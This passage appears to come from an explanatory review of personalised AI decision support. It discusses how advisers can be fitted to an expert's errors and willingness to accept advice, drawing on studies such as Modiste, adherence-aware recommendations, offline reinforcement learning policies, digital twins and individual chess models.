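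The chance $r$ is easy to get wrong. In the paper, the final check before each recommendation estimates it from the case alone, which would give 85% for Alice's A cases. But Alice is right on 95% of those cases, so her disagreement is evidence against the adviser, and the adviser is right in only 23% of the A cases where they disagree. Her error profile does influence the choice of rules during training, which counts her actual decisions, but the final check doesn't use it.

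### Tests of the value-of-advice framework

Wolczynski and colleagues simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and employees leaving a company. Each expert was right 60% of the time on some cases and 95% or 100% on the others. To simulate acceptance, they used a formula that an earlier study had validated on real people's responses to AI advice. It combines the two confidences into $w$, the adviser's chance of being right as the expert perceives it. With the paper's settings, the chance of acceptance then works out as

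$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7.5(2w-1)}}.$$

Acceptance is 18% when $w$ is 40% and 82% when $w$ is 60%, so these experts switch sharply from rejecting to accepting.

The study compared an adviser trained only for accuracy on the task with one built from the same kind of rules but fitted to the expert's errors, discretion and tolerance for contradictions. In one heart-disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and the task-only adviser 78%. The task-only adviser made the expert's results worse even when contradictions carried no penalty. In all eight settings of the main comparison, including this one, the personalised adviser either improved on the expert's unaided results or did no harm.

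In one case study, the adviser was fitted to a simulated expert that diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about everyone. Judging by the expert's overall accuracy of 87.5%, about one patient in twelve was a woman, yet 65% of the personalised adviser's contradictions concerned women. The expert accepted the personalised adviser's advice about women nearly twice as often as the task-only adviser's, because the personalised adviser favoured rules with high confidence. A version that ignored discretion also gave highly accurate advice about women, but the expert rejected more of it.

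When the researchers gave the expert a more realistic confidence of about 60% for women, she needed less convincing, so the personalised adviser contradicted her more often and with lower confidence.

Another case study, with less reassuring results, penalised a missed case of heart disease three times as heavily as a false alarm and did not penalise contradictions. The expert was more willing to accept advice that pointed to disease. The personalised adviser led her to correct 70.6% of her missed diagnoses in younger patients, compared with 49.2% for the task-only adviser. Her total errors still rose by 17.6% with the personalised adviser, almost entirely because of false alarms, and by 41.4% with the task-only adviser.

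Whether that is worthwhile depends on the 3-to-1 ratio, which the designer chose. The adviser contradicted the expert on 27.9% of cases and was right in only 35.1% of those contradictions, yet it displayed an average confidence of 86.5% in them. The same problem arose with Alice's A cases. The displayed confidence is a rule's accuracy on all the training cases it covers, including those where the expert would have agreed, and the rule is much less accurate when it disagrees with a good expert.

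Most of these confident warnings were wrong. A real cardiologist would surely notice and start to ignore them, but the simulated one can't, because her acceptance formula never changes. That formula also explains why the discretion model ranked accepted recommendations above rejected ones more than 90% of the time, since acceptance depended on the same two confidences that the model received as input.

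The researchers tested the effect of errors in the discretion model by making the expert's behaviour drift away from it. The advice became less beneficial, and in some high-cost settings it did harm. The researchers recommend testing every adviser with its expert on risk-free cases and not using it if she does better alone. In the simulation, this check prevented these losses.

### When one decision affects the next

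The readings of separate X-rays don't affect one another, but the steps in treating one patient do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, studied recommendations for such sequences. In their model, an expert follows the recommended policy with probability $\theta$ at each step and otherwise does what she has always done:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{recommended}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{usual}}.$$

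The adherence level $\theta$ is a constant form of discretion. If an adviser ignores it, even excellent recommendations can do harm.

In one of their examples, the expert's usual course has a value of 0.50, and the recommended course has a value of 0.55 if she follows it throughout. The recommended course begins with a step she never normally takes, such as prescribing a new treatment, and her own instinct about what to do next is bad. If she follows each recommendation 90% of the time, she has a 9% chance of starting the treatment and then mismanaging it. The expected value drops to 0.455, below the 0.50 she would get without advice. She would have to follow more than 95% of the recommendations to benefit.

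The best advice for such an expert is therefore to keep to the familiar treatment, even though that isn't the best decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that recommendations adjusted for adherence never do worse than her usual practice if the model of the problem, her habits and $\theta$ are all correct. They also show that the same recommendations are optimal whether she deviates at random or in the most harmful way possible while following at least a share $\theta$ of the advice, so the designer doesn't need to know why she deviates.

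They calculated how much value is lost by ignoring adherence in a standard problem about when to repair a machine. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, recommendations designed for perfect adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable value. If the operator usually repaired the machine once it had broken down, the loss was at most 4.01%. In the first case, adjusting the recommendations for adherence made no difference once adherence reached 88%.

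For independent decisions like Alice's, however, the adjustment doesn't change which advice is best if adherence is uniform, because $p$ in the formula $p(m-h)$ changes the size of the effect but not its sign. The expert's discretion affects which advice is best only when adherence varies with the case or the advice, when contradicting the expert has a downside, or when one decision leads to another.

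There is less evidence from real workplaces. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. They also cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Changing the recommendation for orders that workers were likely to override reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This result supports adapting advice to how likely people are to accept it, although the change targeted certain orders rather than individual workers.

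### When the correct answer is missing or late

All these methods estimate an error profile by comparing the expert's decisions with correct answers, which are often unavailable in medicine. Whether the correct answer becomes known can also depend on the expert's own decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns the truth only when she acts, for example by taking a biopsy. In this model, even a perfectly rational doctor may never find out how good the machine is, and may overrule it indefinitely.

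A designer who relies on the same records will misjudge the doctor too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a radiologist sends 60 patients for biopsy, which confirms 30 cancers. The records don't include the 20 cancers she missed, so she appears to find every cancer when she finds only 60%. Giving a further test to a random fifth of the other 940 patients would reveal about 4 of the missed cancers, and multiplying the number found by five would, on average, give the correct total missed. But by chance the test could find 1 or 8, which would put her estimated detection rate at 86% or 43%.

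A panel of senior radiologists can supply answers sooner, but panels make mistakes as well. If the panel is right with chance $t$ and its errors are independent of the expert's, she will agree with it at a rate of

$$ht+(1-h)(1-t).$$

With a panel that is right 95% of the time, Alice's 95% accuracy on A cases would appear to be 90.5%, and Bob's 75% would appear to be 72.5%. A designer who knows the panel's accuracy $t$ can reverse this calculation. But if the expert and the panel tend to miss the same faint findings, she will appear more accurate than she is, and the adviser will stay silent on cases where she needs advice.

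It is even possible to estimate accuracy with no correct answers at all, from how often three independent readers agree. Suppose each reader is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and better than chance. If $g_{12}$ is the rate at which readers 1 and 2 agree, then

$$2g_{12}-1=(2h_1-1)(2h_2-1),$$

and likewise for the other two pairs. On A cases, Alice agrees with Bob 72.5% of the time and with the adviser 81.5% of the time, and Bob agrees with the adviser 67.5% of the time. Solving the three equations gives

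$$2h_{\text{Alice}}-1=\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.63}{0.35}}=0.9,$$

so $h_{\text{Alice}}$ is 95%, which is correct.

This calculation depends on Alice's and the adviser's errors being independent. If they shared enough errors to agree on 88% of the A cases, with everything else unchanged, the same calculation would give her an accuracy of 99.4%. Shared errors are a serious danger with a language model trained on radiologists' reports, because it may have learned to miss what radiologists miss.

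Discretion is easier to observe, because the expert accepts or rejects a recommendation at once. But the adviser must also estimate whether she accepts right recommendations more often than wrong ones, which again requires the correct answers.

### When the expert changes

An error profile also goes out of date. If Alice learns from the advice on B cases and her own accuracy there rises from 70% to 88%, the policy that used to help her would now lower her average accuracy, from 91.5% without advice to 90.6% with it.

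The records may be slow to show this. If they contain 300 B cases from before she improved and 100 from after, her measured accuracy is 74.5%, and the adviser keeps contradicting her. Using only the latest 100 would give about 88%, but with a standard error of 3 points, too large to tell whether she is now better than the adviser. Choosing how many cases to use is even harder when answers arrive six months late, because even the newest complete records reflect her accuracy half a year ago.

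Wolczynski and colleagues suggest monitoring the adviser's performance and retraining it when results get worse. Neither can happen faster than the correct answers come in. The expert must also keep recording her own judgement before she sees each recommendation, and fitting SLOG to her would require the same. If she knows that advice is coming, she may put less effort into that judgement, which would then understate her skill.

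An expert's discretion in following advice can change faster than their skill, since a few bad recommendations may make them stop listening. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a rational doctor's opinion of the machine can fluctuate forever, so she may accept a recommendation one month and reject the same one the next.

Withholding advice makes these changes harder to detect. If the adviser stays silent on A cases because Alice used to accept too many of its wrong recommendations there, it collects no new evidence on how she would respond now. An adviser that learns while in use therefore has to give some advice that it would withhold if it relied only on its current estimates.

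## Choosing what kind of help a person gets

Learning by trial how a person responds to advice is harder when the adviser can help in several ways. For a chest X-ray, it might show the radiologist nothing, a classifier's prediction, an explanation of what to look for, the opinions of colleagues or a language model's answer. A decision-support policy is a rule that picks one of these options for a given person and case. Alice, from the previous section, would do best with a policy that shows her nothing on A cases and a recommendation on B cases.

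A policy that chooses what kind of help a person gets picks from ready-made options and doesn't change their wording, so it needs far less data than tuning a language model. The evidence comes from lay people and from simulations based on them, and only one of the tasks used a language model.

### Contextual bandits

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds has to decide how many coins to spend on finding the best one. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees information relevant to the odds before each play. For a decision-support policy, the machines are the kinds of help, the information is the case, and the payout is a correct decision by the person.

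The adviser can give only one kind of help on each case, so it never learns what the person would have decided with a different kind. It has to compare results across similar cases instead.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, used this idea to build Modiste, a program that learns a separate policy for each user. For a given person, let $r_a(x)$ be the chance of a wrong decision on case $x$ with help $a$. The best policy picks the help with the lowest $r_a(x)$, so Modiste only has to estimate these error rates. It starts with no data on the person:

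1. Modiste sets the estimated error rate to 0.5 for every kind of help on every case.
2. A case arrives, and Modiste picks one kind of help to show with it.
3. The person decides, and Modiste compares the decision with the correct answer.
4. Modiste adds the result to its records, updates its estimates and returns to step 2.

If Modiste always picked the help with the lowest estimate, a few unlucky mistakes early on could make it abandon a useful option for good. It therefore subtracts a bonus $b_a(x)$, which is larger for options it has tried less:

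$$\text{help for case }x=\arg\min_a\big[\hat r_a(x)-b_a(x)\big].$$

Suppose the bonus is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of tries. On films like the current one, a radiologist has made 3 errors in 16 tries with a recommendation and 1 error in 4 tries without help. Subtracting the bonus from each error rate gives a score of 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 for the recommendation and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for no help. Modiste picks the lower score, so it gives no help, although the radiologist's error rate has been higher without it. If the radiologist's record without help reaches 2 errors in 8 tries, the score for no help rises to 0.11 and Modiste shows the recommendation again.

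Bhatt and colleagues estimated the error rates in two ways. The linear version (LinUCB) predicts them with a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the case. The nearest-neighbour version finds the most similar past cases and averages the person's errors on them.

### Three kinds of person

Bhatt and colleagues sort people into three profiles:

- **Invariant:** the person is about equally accurate with every kind of help, so the choice doesn't matter.
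- **Strictly better:** one kind of help is at least as good as the others on every kind of case, so the policy should always show it.
- **Varying:** the best kind of help changes from one kind of case to another.

A person's profile isn't enough to tell whether they need an individual policy. If everyone's needs change from case to case in the same way, a single policy that adapts to the case will suit them all. If one kind of help is always better for Alice and another is always better for Bob, each needs only a fixed policy, but someone has to find out which one.

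For the simulations, 20 crowdworkers (10 on each of two tasks) made decisions with randomly assigned kinds of help. The researchers calculated each person's error rates and created simulated people with the same rates.

In one task, people named the animal in a picture with no help, with a model's prediction, or with a consensus showing how several other people had labelled it. The researchers degraded some of the pictures but left birds clear throughout, deer and cats clear for the model, and horses and frogs clear for the consensus. In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and elementary mathematics, with or without a language model's answer.

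The table shows how many percentage points each policy's error rate was above the lowest the simulated person could have achieved over the last 10 of 100 decisions. The group policy gives the kind of help that most of ten previously learned policies would have chosen.

| Policy | Images, strictly better | Images, varying | Knowledge, strictly better | Knowledge, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never any help | 9 | 50 | 18 | 22 |
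| Always the model | 22 | 35 | 18 | 12 |
| Always the consensus | 23 | 27 | – | – |
| Group policy | 18 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Modiste, linear | 17 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Modiste, nearest neighbours | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

For people with invariant profiles, every policy came within about a point of the best possible result. The nearest-neighbour version had the lowest excess error for everyone else, but the difference was statistically significant only for the varying profiles. In the strictly better group, the fixed policies suited some people very well and others very badly, so their averages were too uncertain to compare firmly.

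### The test on 80 people

Bhatt and colleagues then recruited 80 crowdworkers who had not used Modiste before, 30 for the images and 50 for the knowledge questions. Each person worked under one policy, for 100 images or 60 questions. The score was the error rate over the last 10 decisions, after Modiste had time to learn.

On the images, both versions of Modiste had lower error rates than every fixed policy and the group policy. The nearest-neighbour version beat each of the others significantly (p < 0.001), even though only five people tried each policy.

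It's less clear that this benefit came from fitting the policy to the person. The researchers had degraded the same kinds of picture for everyone, so most people probably needed the model for deer and cats and the consensus for horses and frogs. A good group policy could have learned that. The group policy they used was built from the policies of ten pilot participants, and mistakes in those may explain why it did worse. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each participant a finished policy that Modiste had learned from somebody else.

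On the knowledge questions, people with Modiste did better than people without help (p < 0.01) but no better on average than people who always saw the language model's answer. Most participants were more accurate with the model on every kind of question, so an individual policy could improve little. But each group contributed only 100 scored decisions, so the comparison could have missed a difference of five points.

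The model was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022 that was good at three of the four topics but weak at elementary mathematics. Modiste often learned to hide the model's mathematics answers from people who were good at the subject. Current models make far fewer mistakes in elementary mathematics, so there would now be less reason for Modiste to hide their answers on questions like these.

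The final policies differed between participants, which Bhatt and colleagues present as a sign that Modiste adapts to individuals. Some of that variety must be due to chance. Sixty questions spread over four topics and two kinds of help give an average of 7.5 tries per combination, so two people with identical abilities could easily end up with different policies.

Modiste also needs the correct answer as soon as the person decides, because it can't update its estimates without it. Participants were also told after each decision whether they and the help had been right, which gave them a chance to work out for themselves when to trust the help. A radiologist seldom gets either kind of feedback on the same day.

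### Making people think first

A policy can also choose when help appears. Cognitive forcing means designing an adviser so that people have to think before they take its advice. For example, the adviser might require people to make a decision before they see its advice, or hide the advice until they ask for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, compared cognitive forcing designs with simpler ones that explained the AI's recommendations. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance among lay participants, but they tended to trust and like a design less the better they performed with it.

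The benefit also depended on need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People high in this trait gained the most from cognitive forcing. Making everyone decide first would therefore do less for people who dislike effortful thinking, who probably most need a push to think.

Cognitive forcing also complicates the methods in the previous section. TeamRules makes the expert decide before each recommendation, so its records describe how she responds to advice after she has committed to an answer. If a hospital later showed her the advice immediately to save time, her discretion could be quite different.

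### Learning from other people's records

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built need for cognition into the policy itself. Offline reinforcement learning learns from existing records, whereas Modiste learns while someone is using it. Researchers can inspect an offline policy before anyone relies on it, but they can fit it to a new person only through traits she shares with people in the records.

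In their task, participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for instance, is 31 and obese, works as a cook, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. An expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement) supplied the correct answers, each of which depended on one of four things: exercise intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety.

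The researchers simulated the AI, writing its explanations and deciding which of its recommendations would be wrong. The policy could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or the same pair on demand, shown only if the participant clicked. An explanation alone was a short piece of guidance, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals".

The researchers collected records by giving each of 142 crowdworkers 24 questions with randomly assigned kinds of help, and nine more without help to test what they had learned. The policy then distinguished 64 situations, each a combination of the consideration at stake (four options) and four yes-or-no facts: whether the person had a high need for cognition, had done well on the opening questions, and had done well so far on this consideration, and whether the AI was right.

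For each situation $s$ and kind of help $a$, an algorithm called Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from offering that help:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of each update, $s'$ is the situation in the next question, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The reward is

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,d,$$

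where $p$ is 1 if the current answer is correct, and $d$ is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same consideration correctly without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 trains a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains a policy for learning.

The journal version, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, argues that full reinforcement learning suits this problem better than a contextual bandit, because help given now also affects how well people do later. But for the accuracy policy the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0, which removes the term for future rewards, so $Q(s,a)$ is how often people were right in that situation with that help. This policy is therefore a contextual bandit trained on old records, and it produced their clearest results.

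### What the policies did

The accuracy policy mostly showed recommendations or explanations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, it sometimes offered help on demand instead of withholding it. This made little difference, because these participants clicked to see the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait.

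Policies trained to improve accuracy did not differ significantly between people high and low in need for cognition, but policies trained to improve learning did (p = 0.002). Buçinca and colleagues tested this by reassigning participants to the two groups at random 1,000 times and training new policies each time. In about 10% of these runs, the accuracy policies for the random groups differed more than those for the real groups, so the real difference could be chance. The learning policies gave explanations alone and help on demand more often to people low in need for cognition.

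Two experiments then tested the policies on new lay participants, some paid and some volunteers. The first had 316 participants and compared the accuracy policy and the learning policy with always showing a recommendation and an explanation. The second had 964 participants and added three policies: one that always showed only an explanation, one that picked the help at random, and one trained for both accuracy and learning.

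In both experiments, people made significantly more correct decisions with the accuracy policy than when they were always given a recommendation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the second experiment, the policy also led to more correct decisions than explanations alone or random help. With the policy, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. Buçinca and colleagues describe both results as complementarity.

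That description is generous, because the policy used information about when the AI was wrong. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, this information also reveals the right answer, so the system could have scored 100% alone by switching its answer whenever it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that using this information is unrealistic and say that it made the results easier to interpret. A real adviser would have only an estimate of its own reliability, so the policy would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

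Even with perfect knowledge, much of the possible gain went unused. The 75% group would have reached 88% if its members had been right whenever the AI was right and 59% of the time otherwise.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the final test with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02), but no better than people who had always seen recommendations. In the second, there was no significant difference on the final test between people with the learning policy and people with any other policy. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the second experiment had fewer questions with help (15 instead of 21), so people had less to learn from. Their explanations also covered facts about exercise but not how to weigh one consideration against another.

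### Explanations without recommendations

One result from the second experiment is directly relevant to learning to guide. People low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also over-relied on the AI more. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither appeared among people high in need for cognition.

Buçinca and colleagues counted every wrong answer given with help from a mistaken AI as over-reliance, even if the person would have got it wrong alone. This inflates the totals, but it shouldn't favour one kind of help over the other, because the researchers assigned participants to the policies at random.

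The explanations were true even when the AI was wrong. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, the AI might wrongly favour running because it "maximizes the intensity the person is capable of exerting". Running may do that, but it doesn't help with flexibility. A participant who reads only this explanation has to notice that it doesn't address the person's goal. The researchers suggest that some people thought about such explanations and found them plausible, which would mean that over-reliance isn't always a sign of inattention and that removing the recommendation doesn't by itself prevent it.

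### The 2026 publication

Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, announced this work in 2026 as a new study of AI advice that adapts to each user. The journal version behind the announcement reports the same two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, so it adds no independent evidence.

The announcement also makes the system sound more practical than it was. Harvard SEAS says it considers how confident the AI is, but in the experiments the policy used information about whether the AI was right. The system placed people in one of two personality groups and adjusted for how well they had answered earlier questions, rather than learning about each user individually as Modiste does.

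### When an individual policy is worth learning

Testing two kinds of help on someone means sometimes giving her the worse one. Suppose a hospital gives everyone the kind that suits most people, but it is the wrong choice for a share $u$ of them. The right choice makes a person more accurate by $\delta$ than the wrong one. To find out which kind suits each person, the adviser tries both kinds $n$ times and then keeps the better one.

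A person who already had the right help loses $\delta$ on each of the $n$ trials of the other kind. A person who had the wrong help gains $\delta$ on all her cases except the $n$ trials of the old kind. Over $N$ cases, if the trials identify the better option correctly, the average gain per person is

$$u\,\delta(N-n)-(1-u)\,\delta n=\delta\,(uN-n).$$

The trials are therefore worth running once $N$ exceeds $n/u$. The table uses this rule, with $n$ large enough for the true difference to be twice its standard error. Trials of that size would point to the wrong option about 2% of the time.

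| Accuracy with the better and worse help | Trials of each kind | Cases to break even if 1 person in 5 needs the other help | If 1 in 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 | 75 | 30 |
| 80% and 70% | 148 | 740 | 296 |
| 80% and 75% | 556 | 2,780 | 1,112 |

These numbers apply to one kind of case, so a policy covering fractures, pneumothoraces and enlarged hearts would need separate trials for each. A bandit can use fewer trials because it shifts towards the better option as results come in, instead of splitting the trials evenly. It could also start from the group's error rates, which would usually be a better first guess than Modiste's 0.5.

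The image task was near the top row, with large differences that a short session could reveal. On the knowledge questions, the language model's answer suited nearly everyone, so $u$ was small and there was little for the trials to detect. Radiologists using the chest X-ray classifier are probably closer to the bottom row, because the gains that Yu and colleagues measured across all findings differed so little from one radiologist to another.

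A hospital could reduce the risk by running the trials on archived films with known diagnoses. Feedback would be immediate, and no patient would receive a worse diagnosis because the adviser was experimenting. The trials would still take up the expert's time, and she might read archived films less carefully than those of patients awaiting a result.

A better estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong would help every user from their first case, without trials on individuals. Most of the gain from Buçinca and colleagues' accuracy policy seems to have come from knowing this. An individual policy makes most sense for achieving the remaining gain, on common kinds of case where experts differ widely in the help they need.

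## Representing an individual's habits in a language model

A policy that picks from ready-made kinds of help can't change the content of that help. To write guidance for one expert, a language model needs information about her. A designer can describe her in the prompt (the text the model receives), retrieve her past decisions, train a few extra parameters for her, or train a second, smaller model to generate instructions for the first on how to write for her. The evidence on these methods comes from chess players, survey respondents and simulated readers, not from experts receiving advice at work.

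Suppose a hospital has 2,000 reports by the radiologist who often overlooks a small pneumothorax, along with the confirmed diagnoses. Forty of the films she read show a small pneumothorax, and 20 of those also show a rib fracture. She missed the pneumothorax on 14 of the 20 films with a fracture but on only 2 of the 20 without one, so she probably stops searching once she has found a fracture. Her colleagues miss about 15% whether or not there is a fracture.

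### Imitation and advice

A model could use these records to imitate her by predicting what she will write. On the film with the cracked rib and the small pneumothorax, a good imitation would report the fracture and add "no pneumothorax". That would be worse than no advice, because it would confirm her mistake. But an adviser needs the same prediction, because it can only counter an error it has predicted.

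The adviser therefore has to combine two estimates, one about the film and one about her:

$$\text{risk of a miss}=P(\text{finding present})\times P(\text{she overlooks it, if present}).$$

Suppose an image model gives each of two films a 30% chance of showing a pneumothorax, and only one of them has a visible fracture. The risk that a pneumothorax is present and this radiologist misses it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% on the film with the fracture and 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% on the other. For an average colleague, the risk is 4.5% on both. An adviser that describes the edge of the lung whenever the risk exceeds 5% would describe it to her only on the film with the fracture, and would not describe it to the colleague on either film.

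Fine-tuning one model on a radiologist's reports would mix its estimate of what she would write with its estimate of what the film shows. The model would learn that she usually writes "no pneumothorax" after noting a rib fracture, and its own reading of the film would become least reliable where she needs help.

### A written profile

The simplest method is to describe the expert's habits in the prompt. For a radiologist, the description might be "often misses a small pneumothorax when a rib is broken; reads only the first two lines". This method needs no training and very little data. The radiologist can read the description and object to it, and the hospital can keep it when switching to another model.

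But whoever writes the description has to know what to include. The radiologist can't report a blind spot she is unaware of. A summary of her records might give her miss rate for small pneumothoraces as 40% but omit that the rate is higher when the film also shows a fracture. The adviser would then warn her too often on films without a fracture and underestimate the risk on films with one. A word like "often" also gives no exact rate, so the model has to estimate it.

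Research on digital twins shows that even a very long profile may add little. A digital twin is a language model that has extensive information about one real person and is meant to answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two large projects. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. On survey questions they had not seen, the twins reproduced people's answers 86% as often as the people themselves did. The other project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. Its twins were right 71.7% of the time, about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

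People's inconsistency limits how accurate the twins can be, but that limit can be higher than 82%, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question with probability $q$ each time. Two of her answers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, whereas the best possible prediction is right with probability $\max(q,1-q)$. At $q=0.9$, she agrees with herself 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time. If every question were like this one, the twins would have reached about 80% of what was possible, not 88%.

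A more serious problem is that a twin can score well by predicting what most people would say. If 85% of radiologists find the pneumothorax on a certain film, a model that predicts success for everyone is right about 85% of them but cannot identify those who will miss it.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested whether twins capture the differences between people. In 19 pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they modelled at only 0.20 on average, which is about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. People's inconsistency can't explain a correlation that low. Even if their answers on two occasions correlated at just 0.5, a perfect model of their stable views would correlate with their answers at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71.

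Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they used the Twin-2K-500 data to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The digital twins could reproduce an average effect but gave little information about which individuals departed from it. Randomly shuffling such answers among the participants wouldn't change the average. Newer models and more background information improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers a researcher would need.

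That kind of success is of little use in a personalised adviser, because pooled records already show what the average radiologist misses. The only reason to add a profile is to capture how this radiologist differs. Her profile does have one advantage over a twin's, because a sentence about missing a pneumothorax bears directly on the decision. Many of the reconstructed studies had no obvious connection with the information the twins were given about each person.

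### Retrieving past decisions

Retrieval puts a person's past decisions in the prompt instead of a summary of them. When a radiologist gets a new film, a program compares embeddings to find, say, the ten most similar films in the archive. It then gives the language model her report and the confirmed diagnosis for each one. This needs a searchable archive but no training. A new case can be retrieved as soon as someone confirms its diagnosis, which helps when her error profile changes.

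It can also reveal patterns that nobody has described. For the film with the cracked rib, the program might find two earlier films on which she reported the fracture and missed the pneumothorax. The language model could then infer that she tends to miss a pneumothorax when she finds a fracture, even if this wasn't in her profile.

The search may also return nothing useful. A broken rib may dominate a film's embedding, while the thin line at the edge of the lung that marks a small pneumothorax hardly affects it. Suppose 100 of her films show a rib fracture, including the 20 that also show a small pneumothorax, and the program in effect picks ten of the 100 at random. On average, two of the ten show a pneumothorax, but about one time in ten none does. The program could search specifically for films with a pneumothorax, but only if something had already suggested one.

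Good matches can also mislead the language model. It may treat two misses as proof of a habit, when they are only weak evidence. Or, given ten reports in her style, it may simply write another that repeats her mistake.

### Extra parameters for one person

A designer can instead represent a person by a vector, a list of numbers that the model receives as an extra input. Training adjusts the vector and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The vector can capture habits that are hard to put into words, but training it requires many of the person's decisions, and nobody can read it to check what it has captured.

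A vector trained to predict the wording of the radiologist's 2,000 reports would mostly capture her phrasing, not her errors. At 50 words each, the reports contain 100,000 words, and her 16 misses affect perhaps a few dozen of those. Training the vector to predict whether she marks each finding as present or absent would work better. That could supply one of the individual terms missing from HD-RL's objective, her accuracy without help, but it would not capture how she responds to guidance.

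Chess provides much more data on individual decisions. Maia is a neural network, not a language model, that predicts the moves of typical players at a given rating (a measure of playing strength). McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the whole network for each of 400 online players. On average, a player's own copy predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of that player's moves than the best general version. The table shows how the result depended on the number of games. It excludes each player's first five moves.

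| Games by the player | General model | Player's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the model overfitted.

The individual models were better at predicting both good moves and blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used them to identify who had played a set of 100 games, by checking which model best predicted the moves. They picked the right player out of 400 in 98.3% of cases. They were right in 98.9% of cases when they used only blunders, defined as moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, which shows that players make their own characteristic mistakes and that a model can learn to reproduce them.

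Identifying a player is much easier than predicting her next move, though, because small differences in accuracy add up over many moves. Over 3,000 moves, a model with 55% accuracy gets about 1,650 right, and one with 50% accuracy gets about 1,500. Chance seldom shifts either total by more than about 55, so the two models are easy to tell apart even though the better one is wrong on nearly half the moves.

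Familiar positions also made players easier to identify. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only the moves after each player's fifteenth, by which point almost every position is new, they identified 55% of the players. Part of that drop comes from having fewer moves, but the lower figure is probably still a better guide to radiology, where every film is new.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that chess players practise on the mistakes to which a model of their own play assigns a higher probability than the general model does. These are mistakes that the player tends to make and others at the same level tend to avoid. The same comparison could identify the films on which one radiologist needs different guidance than her colleagues do.

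### Fewer games and stronger players

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours. Their method, Maia4All, needs only 20. It first trains a shared model together with vectors for many players who have long records. For a new player, it starts from the average of the vectors of the most similar of these players, then adjusts it using the new player's own moves.

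Starting a new player's vector from those of similar players, then fitting it to 20 of the player's own games, raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. The starting point alone gave 51.7%, so most of the gain came from the player's own moves. A hospital could likewise start a new radiologist's vector from those of similar colleagues. But 20 games contain about 800 positions, more than three times the 240 readings each participant gave in Yu and colleagues' repeated design.

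Tang and colleagues also used the two-stage method to make a language model imitate individual authors. With 2,000 tokens of an author's text, the shared first stage reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) from 16.8 to 16.5. The improvement is small and concerns writing style rather than decisions.

Experts may be harder to tell apart than amateurs. McIlroy-Young and colleagues saw smaller gains in their early attempts with grandmasters, which they attributed to the fact that the strongest players usually choose near-optimal moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports training vectors for 16 chess champions, with average accuracy rising only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

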